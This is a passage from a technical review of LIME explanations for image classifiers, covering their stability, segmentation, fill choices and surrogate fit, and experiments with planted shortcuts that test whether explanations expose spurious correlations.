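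Tan and colleagues also asked ten people to rate LIME and GLIME maps from 1 to 5. For correctly classified pictures, participants rated how well the maps matched their intuition, and GLIME scored 3.37 against 2.96 for LIME. These ratings have the same flaw as comparing maps with boxes around the object, because an accurate map of a shortcut would score badly. For misclassified pictures, participants rated how much the maps helped explain the mistake, which is more relevant, and GLIME's lead was larger, at 3.42 against 2.33.

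## Measured stability and fidelity

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's weights converge as the number of copies grows, but analysts usually run LIME only once, with about 1,000 copies. Another run would draw different masks and give somewhat different weights. The map also depends on the segments and the fill, which stay the same across runs with the same settings. Researchers have measured each of these effects, nearly always with a class score or probability as the target. The one exception below is a study of networks that predict human ratings.

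### Random masks

Lindl and colleagues isolated the effect of the masks by keeping the superpixels fixed. They explained InceptionV3's top class for 100 ImageNet photographs, ten times each, with LIME's default settings. They compared ordinary LIME with two versions that fill hidden regions with generated content: LIME-G, an earlier method, and their own, LILI. For each photograph, they took the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, regardless of sign, and measured how well the ten runs agreed on their ranking. The measure was Kendall's W:

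$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2(k^3-k)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs, $k$ is the number of superpixels, and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each superpixel's total rank and the average total. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about $1/m$, or 0.1 in this case.

| Method | Fill | Mean W | Standard deviation | Equivalent rank correlation between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
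| LIME | mean colour | 0.889 | 0.080 | 0.88 |
| LILI | generated by LaMa | 0.852 | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| LIME-G | generated by DeepFill | 0.723 | 0.184 | 0.69 |

So ordinary LIME mostly reproduced its own ranking. But the ten superpixels came from the average of all the runs, so the result doesn't show whether each run would have picked the same ten.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found much weaker agreement. They ran LIME on a ResNet-50 five times for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 500 copies per run and filling hidden regions with grey. The average rank correlation between two maps was 0.57 with 50 superpixels and 0.16 with 150. They compared whole maps pixel by pixel, so their figures include the many regions with weights near zero, whose order is mostly noise. This method of comparison and the smaller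 number of copies probably explain much of the gap between the two studies.

A rough calculation shows why more superpixels make the maps less stable. Suppose all copies count equally and each superpixel is visible half the time. If $V$ is the variance of the target across the copies, the random error in each weight has a variance of about $4(1-R^2)V/n$, where $n$ is the number of copies. The average squared weight is $4R^2V/d$, where $d$ is the number of superpixels. If the weights average about zero and $n$ is much larger than $d$, the expected correlation between two runs is

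$$\rho\approx\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{d}{n}\cdot\dfrac{1-R^2}{R^2}}$$

With 60 superpixels and 1,000 copies, this gives 0.94 when R squared is 0.5 but only 0.65 when R squared is 0.1. Unstable maps can therefore indicate that a linear surrogate fits badly.

### The number of copies

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, varied the number of copies while explaining AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They combined the deletion and insertion tests into one score and didn't compare repeated runs. The score, in percentage points, is the average class probability when they hid the least important pixels first minus the average when they hid the most important first, so higher is better.

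With about 49 superpixels, LIME scored 6.8 with 50 copies, 24.1 with 400, and 25.8 with several thousand. The score with 50 copies is low because the regression has 50 unknowns (49 weights and a constant) and can usually fit 50 outputs exactly, including their noise. Averaging the outputs of the copies in which a superpixel was visible, as RISE does, scored 16.0 with 50 copies. A few hundred copies seem to be enough for this many superpixels.

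LIME's score also depended heavily on the kind of mask. With 400 copies, it fell from 24.1 to 15.6 when Pihlgren and Främling replaced random masks with ones that hid as few or as many superpixels as possible.

People who use too few copies are usually trying to save time. In *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020), InceptionV3 took about 20 seconds to process 100 copies of a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, and three runs of that size gave noticeably different maps. Time is less of a constraint on newer hardware, where LIME's default settings took Lindl and colleagues 4.4 seconds per photograph.

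### Segmentation

The segments determine which regions can receive a weight, as Telnoff and colleagues emphasise. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, an early test, used a ResNet-50 that detects malaria in pictures of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, the study compared LIME's top superpixel with the area a person had marked as relevant. The average overlap, measured with the Jaccard index, was 0.52 for LIME's default Quickshift, 0.86 for Felzenszwalb's algorithm, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for Compact-Watershed. The study reports no repeated runs.

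This comparison exaggerates the differences between the algorithms. The researchers tuned every algorithm except the default Quickshift to maximise the overlap, and Quickshift reached 0.89 when tuned. A score of 0.98 is surprisingly high for the overlap between one superpixel and a hand-marked area, and would be easier to understand if the calculation had included the background. Comparing maps with hand-marked areas also lowers the score of a map that correctly shows the classifier relying on a shortcut outside those areas.

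Pihlgren and Främling's test doesn't have this problem, because it checks the maps against the classifier. Replacing a square grid with SLIC raised LIME's average score from 15.0 to 17.4. With SLIC, the average score stayed between 17.1 and 18.0 whether the formula for turning outputs into weights came from LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE or a method based on average differences. This supports their conclusion that segmentation matters more than the choice among these formulas, although the number of copies mattered more than either.

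Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, replaced the usual algorithms with SAM (Segment Anything), a model trained to outline objects. They tested their method, DSEG-LIME, on EfficientNetB4 with 100 ImageNet photographs, 256 copies and 16 runs per photograph. An explanation consisted of up to three segments. The first two columns of results count photographs out of 100:

| Segmentation | Class changes when the explanation is hidden | Class survives when only the explanation is visible | Average standard deviation of a weight | Seconds |
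|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEG (SAM) | 72 | 77 | 0.010 | 28.5 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.011 | 16.1 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.011 | 28.6 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.012 | 15.9 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.012 | 15.7 |

The first column shows a large improvement, though DSEG's explanations were also somewhat bigger, which makes that test easier. The improvement in stability is tiny. In another deletion test, DSEG did worse than SLIC with ordinary LIME (1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better) but much better with three variants of LIME (0.44 to 0.50). The 1.12 may be an error, since the variants made little difference elsewhere.

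Object-sized segments should help LIME detect some shortcuts. If SAM outlines all the snow as one segment, LIME can hide it all at once, which solves the problem of interchangeable patches. But DSEG discards segments smaller than 500 pixels and adds leftover area to the nearest segment. It would therefore merge a metal token of 20 by 20 pixels on an X-ray into a neighboring segment, and it could add snow that SAM failed to outline to the dog's segment.

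Small changes to the picture can also move the segments. In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) added noise to ten pictures of handwritten digits and explained a small network's predictions. Under strong noise, the maps changed less when a person had outlined the digit by hand than when an algorithm had chosen all the segments. The test is very small, and Hryniewska and colleagues point out the risk that people won't outline something they don't expect to matter, which is serious when the goal is to find shortcuts.

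### Grey patches and generated content

Hiding image regions with a flat colour can make a classifier predict an unrelated class. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME with grey fill on 200 photographs, using 500 copies of each. The ResNet-50 labelled about a fifth of these 100,000 copies as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a hen-of-the-woods mushroom. The correct class often had a probability near zero whichever regions LIME had hidden, so the surrogate had almost no variation to fit.

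Grey fill also leaves an object's outline visible. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered the bird in 1,000 photographs, InceptionV3 still classified the species correctly in 13.3% of them with grey fill and in 8.9% with generated content. They conclude that generated content removes the bird's features more effectively. In some of the 8.9%, the classifier may have used the background to identify the species, which would be evidence of a shortcut rather than a failure of the fill.

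However, generated content isn't always more realistic than flat colour, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance. This measure compares the means and covariances of a network's activations on two sets of images, and lower values mean the sets are more alike. Lindl and colleagues used it to compare 10,000 photographs with five altered copies of each. LIME's mean-colour fill scored 30.5, while LIME-G, which uses an older generative model than LILI, scored 56.5. LILI scored 6.7.

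A low distance doesn't prove that the fill removed anything, since unaltered copies would score zero. In one example, LILI's generative model redrew three rose hips from slivers left at the edge of the hidden area. To prevent this, LILI can hide a few extra pixels around each superpixel.

The two studies had conflicting results on stability. Agarwal and Nguyen found that generated content raised the rank correlation between runs from 0.57 to 0.67 with 50 superpixels, and from 0.16 to 0.38 with 150. Lindl and colleagues found LIME-G less stable than LIME. They suggest that the content generated for one superpixel depends on which others are hidden, and that enlarging the hidden areas makes neighbouring superpixels overlap.

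The studies may disagree because they used different baselines. Agarwal and Nguyen compared generated content with grey, while Lindl and colleagues compared it with each superpixel's mean colour, which is LIME's default. Mean colour usually changes a picture less than grey does, so more of the copies should remain recognisable. Neither study measured the stability of both flat fills. On present evidence, generated content may be more stable than grey, but there is no reason to expect it to be more stable than mean colour.

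Generated content did improve the maps on other tests. In Agarwal and Nguyen's deletion test on ImageNet, the area under the curve fell from 0.136 to 0.117, where lower is better. Lindl and colleagues cropped each photograph to a rectangle around the highlighted region and scored how small the crop was and how well the classifier still recognised it. LILI's best average was −1.82, against −1.63 for LIME, and lower is again better. LILI took 12.3 seconds per photograph and LIME took 4.4. The cropping test favours compact objects, so it is of little use for assessing how well a method finds shortcuts spread across a background.

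Filling removed regions with plausible content could even hide such a shortcut. If LIME removes one patch of snow, the most plausible replacement is more snow, so the patch will get a weight near zero. When Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill to replace the whole background of bird photographs, it filled the space with pieces of feathers and beaks. The classifier might then still predict a bird for reasons unrelated to the original background.

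### How well the surrogate fits

The measurements so far give little evidence of whether a linear formula describes the classifier well. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2020), in *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation*, report the fit for Google's Inception network on six photographs, with one explanation each. LIME's R squared ranged from 0.35 to 0.74. Inception gave one photograph a probability of 0.99 for the class chameleon, but the surrogate predicted 1.63 for the same photograph. A surrogate fitted to half-hidden copies of a photograph can therefore be far off on the original.

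Their own method reached an R squared of 0.89 to 0.99, but it was tested on a different set of copies. Its masks select only one, two or three neighbouring superpixels, so the surrogate has a much narrower range of cases to fit. R squared is only comparable between methods tested on the same copies.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* measures both fit and stability. The study trained a small add-on for each of six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. It repeated this training ten times per network, with different random starts and data splits. For each of the roughly 138 test pictures, LIME used up to 150 superpixels and 1,200 altered copies.

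| Network | Mean R squared | Range of R squared | Correlation between maps from the ten trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.60 | 0.29–0.82 | 0.85 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.30–0.79 | 0.83 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.54 | 0.24–0.82 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.48 | 0.27–0.77 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.44 | 0.21–0.79 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.44 | 0.23–0.77 | 0.76 |

The correlations reflect both LIME's random masks and real differences between the trained add-ons, so LIME may be more stable than the correlations indicate. The surrogate's fit may be worse than its R squared indicates if the study calculated that value on the same copies it used to fit the surrogate. In that case, 150 weights would give an R squared of about 0.12 even if the outputs were pure noise.

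ResNet152 had more stable maps than VGG19 despite a worse fit. This can happen because, under the formula for $\rho$, the correlation between runs approaches 1 with enough copies for any R squared above zero. For example, with 60 superpixels, 10,000 copies and an R squared of 0.1, two maps would have a correlation of about 0.95, although the surrogate misses 90% of the variation in the target. The feature that responds to any one of six snow patches is such a case, because its weights would be tiny in every run.

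A good fit doesn't guarantee a useful map either. If 60 superpixels contribute equally to a score, a linear surrogate can fit perfectly, but LIME's usual display of five superpixels shows 8% of the total. A segment that mixes a husky's paw with the snow beneath it is also hard to interpret, even if its weight is accurate.

The study also found that maps from different networks usually agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. The predictions of Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, for example, correlated at 0.62 and 0.63 with the human ratings. The maps may still be correct, because the networks may use different information. The two VGG networks apparently relied on general image quality, since their predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity after controlling for quality. An analyst who finds a shortcut in one classifier therefore can't assume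 that another with the same accuracy shares it.

Another comparison used the combined prediction of all 60 trained models. LIME's R squared was about 0.6 to 0.7, but its maps correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by masking small patches one at a time. Some disagreement is expected because LIME hides many regions at once.

### Two proposed repairs

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, let the data decide how many copies to use. Their method applies to the version of LIME that selects superpixels one at a time with the Lasso. At each step, the Lasso picks the superpixel that correlates most strongly with whatever the surrogate hasn't yet explained. S-LIME checks whether the leading candidate, with correlation $\hat c_1$, is far enough ahead of the runner-up, with $\hat c_2$:

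$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2/n$ is the estimated variance of the difference, and the factor of 2 allows for random error in both the current run and a future one. $Z_\alpha$ is a cut-off from the normal distribution, chosen so that a repeat would reverse the order with probability at most $\alpha$. If the lead is too small, S-LIME estimates how many copies it needs and starts again. It needs four times as many copies if the lead is half what the test requires, and 100 times as many if the lead is a tenth.

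If two superpixels matter equally, no number of perturbed copies of the image will settle which ranks higher, so Zhou and colleagues cap the number of copies. Two similar patches of snow could easily push LIME to that cap, and the extra computation would be wasted, since someone looking for a snow shortcut doesn't care which patch comes first. Zhou and colleagues illustrate LIME's instability with tabular breast cancer data, not images. In 100 runs of LIME on one record, with 1,000 synthetic records per run, only three features made the top five every time.

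BayLIME instead combines each new estimate with a prior, a guess about the weights made before the run. For a single superpixel, the result is

$$\hat w=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+q}\,\mu_0+\frac{q}{\lambda+q}\,w_{\text{new}}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior weight, $w_{\text{new}}$ is the estimate from the new copies, and $\lambda$ is the confidence in the prior, expressed as a number of copies. The effective number of new copies, $q$, allows for their closeness weights and for noise in the outputs. The prior can come from explanations of similar pictures or from another method, such as Grad-CAM. Zhao and colleagues report that BayLIME improved both consistency and fidelity in their experiments.

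Some of the gain in consistency occurs whether or not the prior is right. If $\lambda=q$, any prior halves the random variation between runs. Suppose the snow's true weight is 0.4 but the prior is 0, because the analyst expects the classifier to use the dog. The estimates will then vary less between runs, but they will center on about 0.2. A prior based on what the classifier should use is therefore a bad choice for finding shortcuts.

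Knab and colleagues tested both repairs, BayLIME and S-LIME, on images, along with GLIME, the version by Tan and colleagues. With about 21 segments per photograph, the average standard deviation of a weight was between 0.010 and 0.012 for every method, including ordinary LIME. The repairs added at most 3.4 seconds. But neither repair was tested at its best, because BayLIME had no informative prior and S-LIME apparently could not add copies beyond the 256 that every method used. There was also little instability to remove with so few segments.

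### Deep features and named concepts

None of these experiments used a deep feature or a named concept as the target, and there appear to be no published measurements of how stable or faithful LIME's concept maps are. The authenticity study comes closest, because its target is a predicted rating instead of a class output, but a rating combines many features.

The formula for $\rho$ holds for any target, so an analyst can estimate a concept map's stability from its R squared. The analyst can record every deep feature on the same copies, so calculating R squared for all of them requires no extra runs of the network. For named concepts, the CAV also varies, so a proper test would retrain it for each run.

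## Experiments with planted shortcuts

A LIME map can be stable and fit the classifier well without alerting anyone to a shortcut. To test whether explanations expose shortcuts, researchers need a classifier with a known shortcut, so they plant one. They add a signal, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class, train a classifier, and confirm that it relies on the signal. Then they check whether the explanations highlight the signal, or whether people who look at the explanations notice it.

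The network might not use the tag, so the experiment needs to confirm that it does. The most direct check is to paste the tag onto pictures without one and count how many predictions change. A good experiment also includes a second classifier that does not use the tag. Otherwise, a method that highlights tags in every picture, whether or not the classifier uses them, would get a perfect score.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

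For their husky-and-wolf classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They used the output of an early layer of the Inception network as features to train a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

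This is close to an ideal case for LIME. Features from such an early layer mostly respond to colours and edges in small areas, so the classifier's weighted sum is roughly a sum of contributions from separate regions, which LIME's weights can represent accurately. Deeper networks combine regions in more complicated ways.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students answered whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again:

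| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, since 13 more students named snow after seeing them, though at least one student must have named snow and still trusted the classifier. But 12 had already named snow from the photographs and predictions alone, probably because both misclassified photographs broke the usual link between wolves and snow. An ordinary test set from the same source might contain no such photographs.

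Several other things made the shortcut easy to find. Snow is visible, covers a large area and has an everyday name. About half of the ten photographs must have shown it, given the classifier's rule. The students also knew about spurious correlations, and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart.

No group of students saw explanations for a reliable classifier, so the study can't show how often LIME would have made them suspicious without cause. No group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations either, though a second look seems unlikely to account for a rise from 12 to 25.

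In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared equally often in both. They then paired random forests that had almost the same validation accuracy but differed by at least five percentage points in test accuracy. A simulated user looked at explanations from both forests, distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose a forest. LIME led to the better choice more often than a method that removes the most influential features one by one. However, the simulated user always recognised the artificial features, which real people may find difficult.

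### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted a shortcut in the background of images and tested 15 explanation methods, including LIME. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network chose the animal paired with that background 97% of the time, so it had learned the shortcut.

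They scored the maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images $a$ and $b$ in small windows and averages the results. In its standard form, the score for a window is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

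Each map was compared with two ideal maps. The first gives the whole background full importance and the animal none. The second also excludes the animal, but weights the background by the same method's map of the background alone. These are some of the averages over 190 pictures:

| Method | First ideal map | Second ideal map |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
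| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

(The gradient method maps how fast the class score changes with each pixel, and VarGrad maps how much that gradient varies when noise is added to the picture.)

LIME ranked ninth of the 15 methods on the first comparison and third on the second. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identify the planted background. This is probably right for LIME, but the second score is weaker evidence than it looks. A method scores high if it highlights the same parts of the background with and without the animal, even if those parts are a small fraction of the background. That would explain how VarGrad could score best on one comparison and nearly worst on the other. The comparison also lacks scores for a sound classifier, which would show how much of the 0.59 depends on the shortcut.

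The researchers then showed explanations to 54 people, who acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The explanations came from the gradient method, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture) and Integrated Gradients, but not LIME. For these three methods respectively, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds.

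Most people who rated the shortcut classifier noticed that the maps didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended it. They were more firmly against a classifier trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because its predictions were wrong. A shortcut classifier can make correct predictions, so people have to rely on the map to detect the shortcut, and many of these participants were unwilling to reject a classifier because of its map alone.

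### Coloured rectangles and missing watermarks

MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* describes a stricter experiment by Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth, Marco Tulio Ribeiro (the first author of the LIME paper) and Julie Shah. They altered a dataset to weaken every link between the original pictures and their labels, then added a new feature that predicted the label, such as a bright rectangle in a different colour for each class. A classifier can't reach high accuracy on this data without using the new feature. In the bird and dog experiments, a network could use the animal as well as the background, so it was less certain which one it relied on.

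Other versions of the experiment blurred part of the picture, changed its brightness or added a watermark. Since nothing else predicted the label, a good map should have placed nearly 100% of the importance in the altered area. No method came close to that, and most barely reached the random baseline of 50%. Some did worse in certain cases. MIT News gives no separate figures for LIME.

The methods were also better at finding a watermark than at showing that a classifier relied on the absence of one. Suppose a classifier labels watermarked photographs "professional" and all others "tourist". Its evidence for "tourist" is an empty corner where the watermark would be. Mean-colour fill leaves that corner looking empty, so LIME will give it a weight near zero and the map will highlight something else, perhaps the tourist. An analyst who suspects a watermark should therefore explain the "professional"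 label on photographs that have one.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In the birds-and-dogs experiment, the researchers knew where to look for the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person inspecting the classifier doesn't know, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and recognise ten breeds of dog. For each task, they planted one of three signals in a single class: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

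To confirm that a classifier relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score:

$$\mathrm{SC}_j=\Pr\bigl[\hat y(x^+)=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a picture without the signal, $x^+$ is the same picture with it, $\hat y$ is the predicted class, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. The score is the share of pictures whose prediction switches to class $j$ when the signal is added. A classifier counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

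They then compared maps from the two kinds of classifier, using SSIM again:

| Measure | First map | Second map | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | spurious classifier, picture with the signal | ideal map of the signal alone | the method finds a signal the analyst is looking for |
| Cause for concern | spurious classifier, clean picture | normal classifier, same picture | clean pictures give no warning |
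| False alarm | normal classifier, picture with the signal | spurious classifier, same picture | the method can't tell the classifiers apart |
| False alarm against the ideal | normal classifier, picture with the signal | ideal map of the signal alone | the method highlights a signal the classifier ignores |

They tested the gradient method, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, which changes how gradients pass back through the network so that only positive ones survive. LIME was not among them. By the rule of thumb they use, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. The ranges below cover all three tasks:

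| Measure | Tag: first three methods | Tag: Guided Backprop | Blur: first three methods | Blur: Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |
| False alarm against the ideal | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 | not reported | not reported |

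The methods located the tag fairly well and the blur badly. Adebayo and colleagues report similar results for the stripes as for the tag.

Because of false alarms, a highlighted tag in one of these maps is poor evidence that the classifier relies on the tag. For the tag, the known-signal score is on average only 0.08 higher than the false-alarm score against the same ideal map. With the gradient method on dogs, the normal classifier's maps matched the ideal map of the tag better (0.76) than the spurious classifier's did (0.71). Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already compared pairs of classifiers with known differences in which features mattered and found that some methods are more prone to false positives than others.

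Guided Backprop scored highest on nearly every measure, including those where a high score is bad. One likely reason is that its maps are near zero over large areas. SSIM is 1 in any window where both images are blank, so two mostly blank maps get a high SSIM even if they highlight different regions.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. But three of the four methods scored 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity or barely above it, so their maps for the two classifiers looked quite different on clean pictures. By the paper's own logic, such a difference could alert someone. The difference may not mean much, though, because two normal classifiers trained from different random starts might differ just as much, and the paper gives no score for such a pair. An analyst also usually has no second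 classifier to compare against.

The conclusion about the tag is still very plausible, because a map of a clean X-ray can't highlight a tag that isn't there. At most, the map could look odd, and the analyst would have to guess why.

Good performance on known signals is also of limited use, because an analyst who already suspects the tag can calculate the spurious score instead.

### Concepts and training pictures

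The paper also tested TCAV. For bone age, the concepts included the planted signals and parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist. Statistical tests on the TCAV scores detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. If the analyst tested only the hand concepts, the spurious and normal classifiers had indistinguishable scores. Unlike the maps, TCAV showed no sign of false alarms.

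This fits how TCAV works. A score for "wrist" measures sensitivity to the wrist, so there is no reason to expect it to reveal a tag. The same limit applies to any LIME map whose target is a named concept. Maps of individual deep features avoid this limit because nobody has to name the feature in advance, but someone still has to recognise what the map shows.

A third kind of explanation ranks the training pictures by how much each one influenced a prediction. For a test picture with the tag, more of the top-ranked training pictures had tags when the classifier relied on the tag than when it didn't. This exposes the shortcut only if the analyst happens to examine a tagged picture and notices what the top-ranked ones have in common.

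### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. As in 2020, they rated classifiers of dog breeds from 1 to 5. A random half learned beforehand that the classifier might rely on spurious signals, and the others did not. Some saw explanations and a control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

| What people saw | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Spurious classifier, not told | Spurious classifier, told |
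|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that knew about possible signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV has an advantage here because it names what it measures, while someone viewing a heatmap has to work out what the bright area has in common with other pictures.

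The results are a little more favourable to explanations than that summary suggests. Among people who had not been warned, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious classifier 3 and the normal one 4, while the control group rated both 4. So these explanations made unwarned people more doubtful about the spurious classifier, though not enough to reject it. For TCAV, the warning lowered both ratings by a point, which kept the gap between the classifiers at one point but took the spurious one below the midpoint.

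These are small differences between medians on a five-point scale. The informed control group, which saw only predictions, rated the spurious classifier one point higher than the normal one, so a one-point gap can occur even when people see no explanation. Still, the table does not support the conclusion that showing people a heatmap is a reliable way to catch a shortcut.

### How much of this applies to LIME

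The researchers chose the four map methods because they had ranked at the top in the birds-and-dogs experiment, although LIME had scored slightly higher than Guided Backprop on both comparisons there. All four use gradients, but LIME works differently, so only some of the results apply to it.

LIME has exactly the same problem with clean pictures. It can only hide or show what is already in the picture, so masking an X-ray that has no tag cannot add one.

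The false-alarm scores probably don't carry over to LIME. A gradient map can highlight a tag because the tag has sharp, high-contrast edges, even if the classifier's decision doesn't depend on it. With LIME, a tag that doesn't affect the score has a true weight close to zero, leaving only noise from the random masks. With 1,000 copies, an R squared of 0.5 and a target whose standard deviation is 0.2, that noise is about 0.01. LIME's usual display could still highlight such a tag, because it doesn't show how small a weight is.

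LIME has difficulty with small signals because it relies on segmentation. Adebayo and colleagues tested the segmentation step of ACE, a method that automatically groups image segments into concepts, on their planted pictures. This step isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. If a segment contains both the tag and part of a finger bone, LIME can still give it a large weight, but a radiologist may assume the bone is responsible. If the tag is split across three segments and the classifier needs to see all of it, LIME gives each piece only about a quarter of the full effect.

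A blurred background may be even harder to detect with LIME than with gradients. LIME replaces a hidden region with flat colour, which has no more detail than the blur, so the region's weight may be close to zero. In a clean picture, hiding a sharp background with flat colour makes it look blurred, which might raise the score of the class that had blurred backgrounds in training. The background would then get negative weights for that class. In principle, LIME could therefore reveal this shortcut in pictures that don't contain it, but its usual display shows only positive weights, and an analyst would have to guess that blur caused the negative ones. None of these experiments tested this.

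A map that correctly highlights a blurred background shows where the signal is, but not that the signal is the blur. Most people would conclude that the classifier relies on the scenery. The same problem arises with colour, brightness and texture, and it limits every method that explains a prediction by pointing to a region.

The results from human participants are the hardest to transfer to LIME. LIME shows whole patches of the photograph, which are easier to recognise than the scattered dots of a gradient map, and the husky study suggests that people can use them. But that study had no control group and no classifier free of the shortcut. A fair test would use LIME in the blinded design, with the same classifiers and no mistakes that reveal the shortcut.

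None of these experiments covers deliberate deception, though Adebayo and colleagues cite work showing that explanations are easy to manipulate.

### A detector that reads explanations

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a direct reply, argues that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people can see. It replaces the human with a second network, a detector, which takes one explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal classifier. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

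They first show that the older measures can be hard to interpret. They constructed an ideal heatmap, which highlights the planted stripe exactly when it should, and a random one of pure noise. The known-signal measure gave the ideal heatmap 1.000 and the random one 0.965. The detector scored 0.823 with the ideal heatmap and 0.512 with the random one, a much more sensible result. In the earlier paper, however, two random images had an SSIM below 0.001, so the measure must depend heavily on how each team scaled its maps and generated its noise. This is another reason to compare the scores for spurious and normal classifiers instead of reading either one alone.

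The ideal heatmap didn't get a perfect score because it is the same for both classifiers on pictures that have no stripe and belong to another class, so it can't help tell the classifiers apart on those pictures.

The main experiment used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, with one of three planted signals: a small square, a vertical stripe or noise across the whole picture. For each signal, 100 spurious and 100 normal classifiers were trained from different random starts. The detector learned from the explanations of 70 classifiers of each kind and was tested on the other 30 of each, with new pictures. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, the influential training pictures from TraceInCP, and the concepts from Concept Model Extraction, which predicts named properties from a network's activations. This experiment didn't test LIME either.

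The accuracy of the detector, with ranges that cover the three signals, was:

| Explanation and pictures | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps, all pictures | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Heatmaps, clean pictures of other classes | 59–69% | 98–100% |
| Influential pictures, all pictures | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Influential pictures, clean pictures of other classes | 71–86% | 62–84% |
| Concepts, all pictures | 71–74% | 57–72% |
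| Concepts, clean pictures of other classes | 58–65% | 56–64% |

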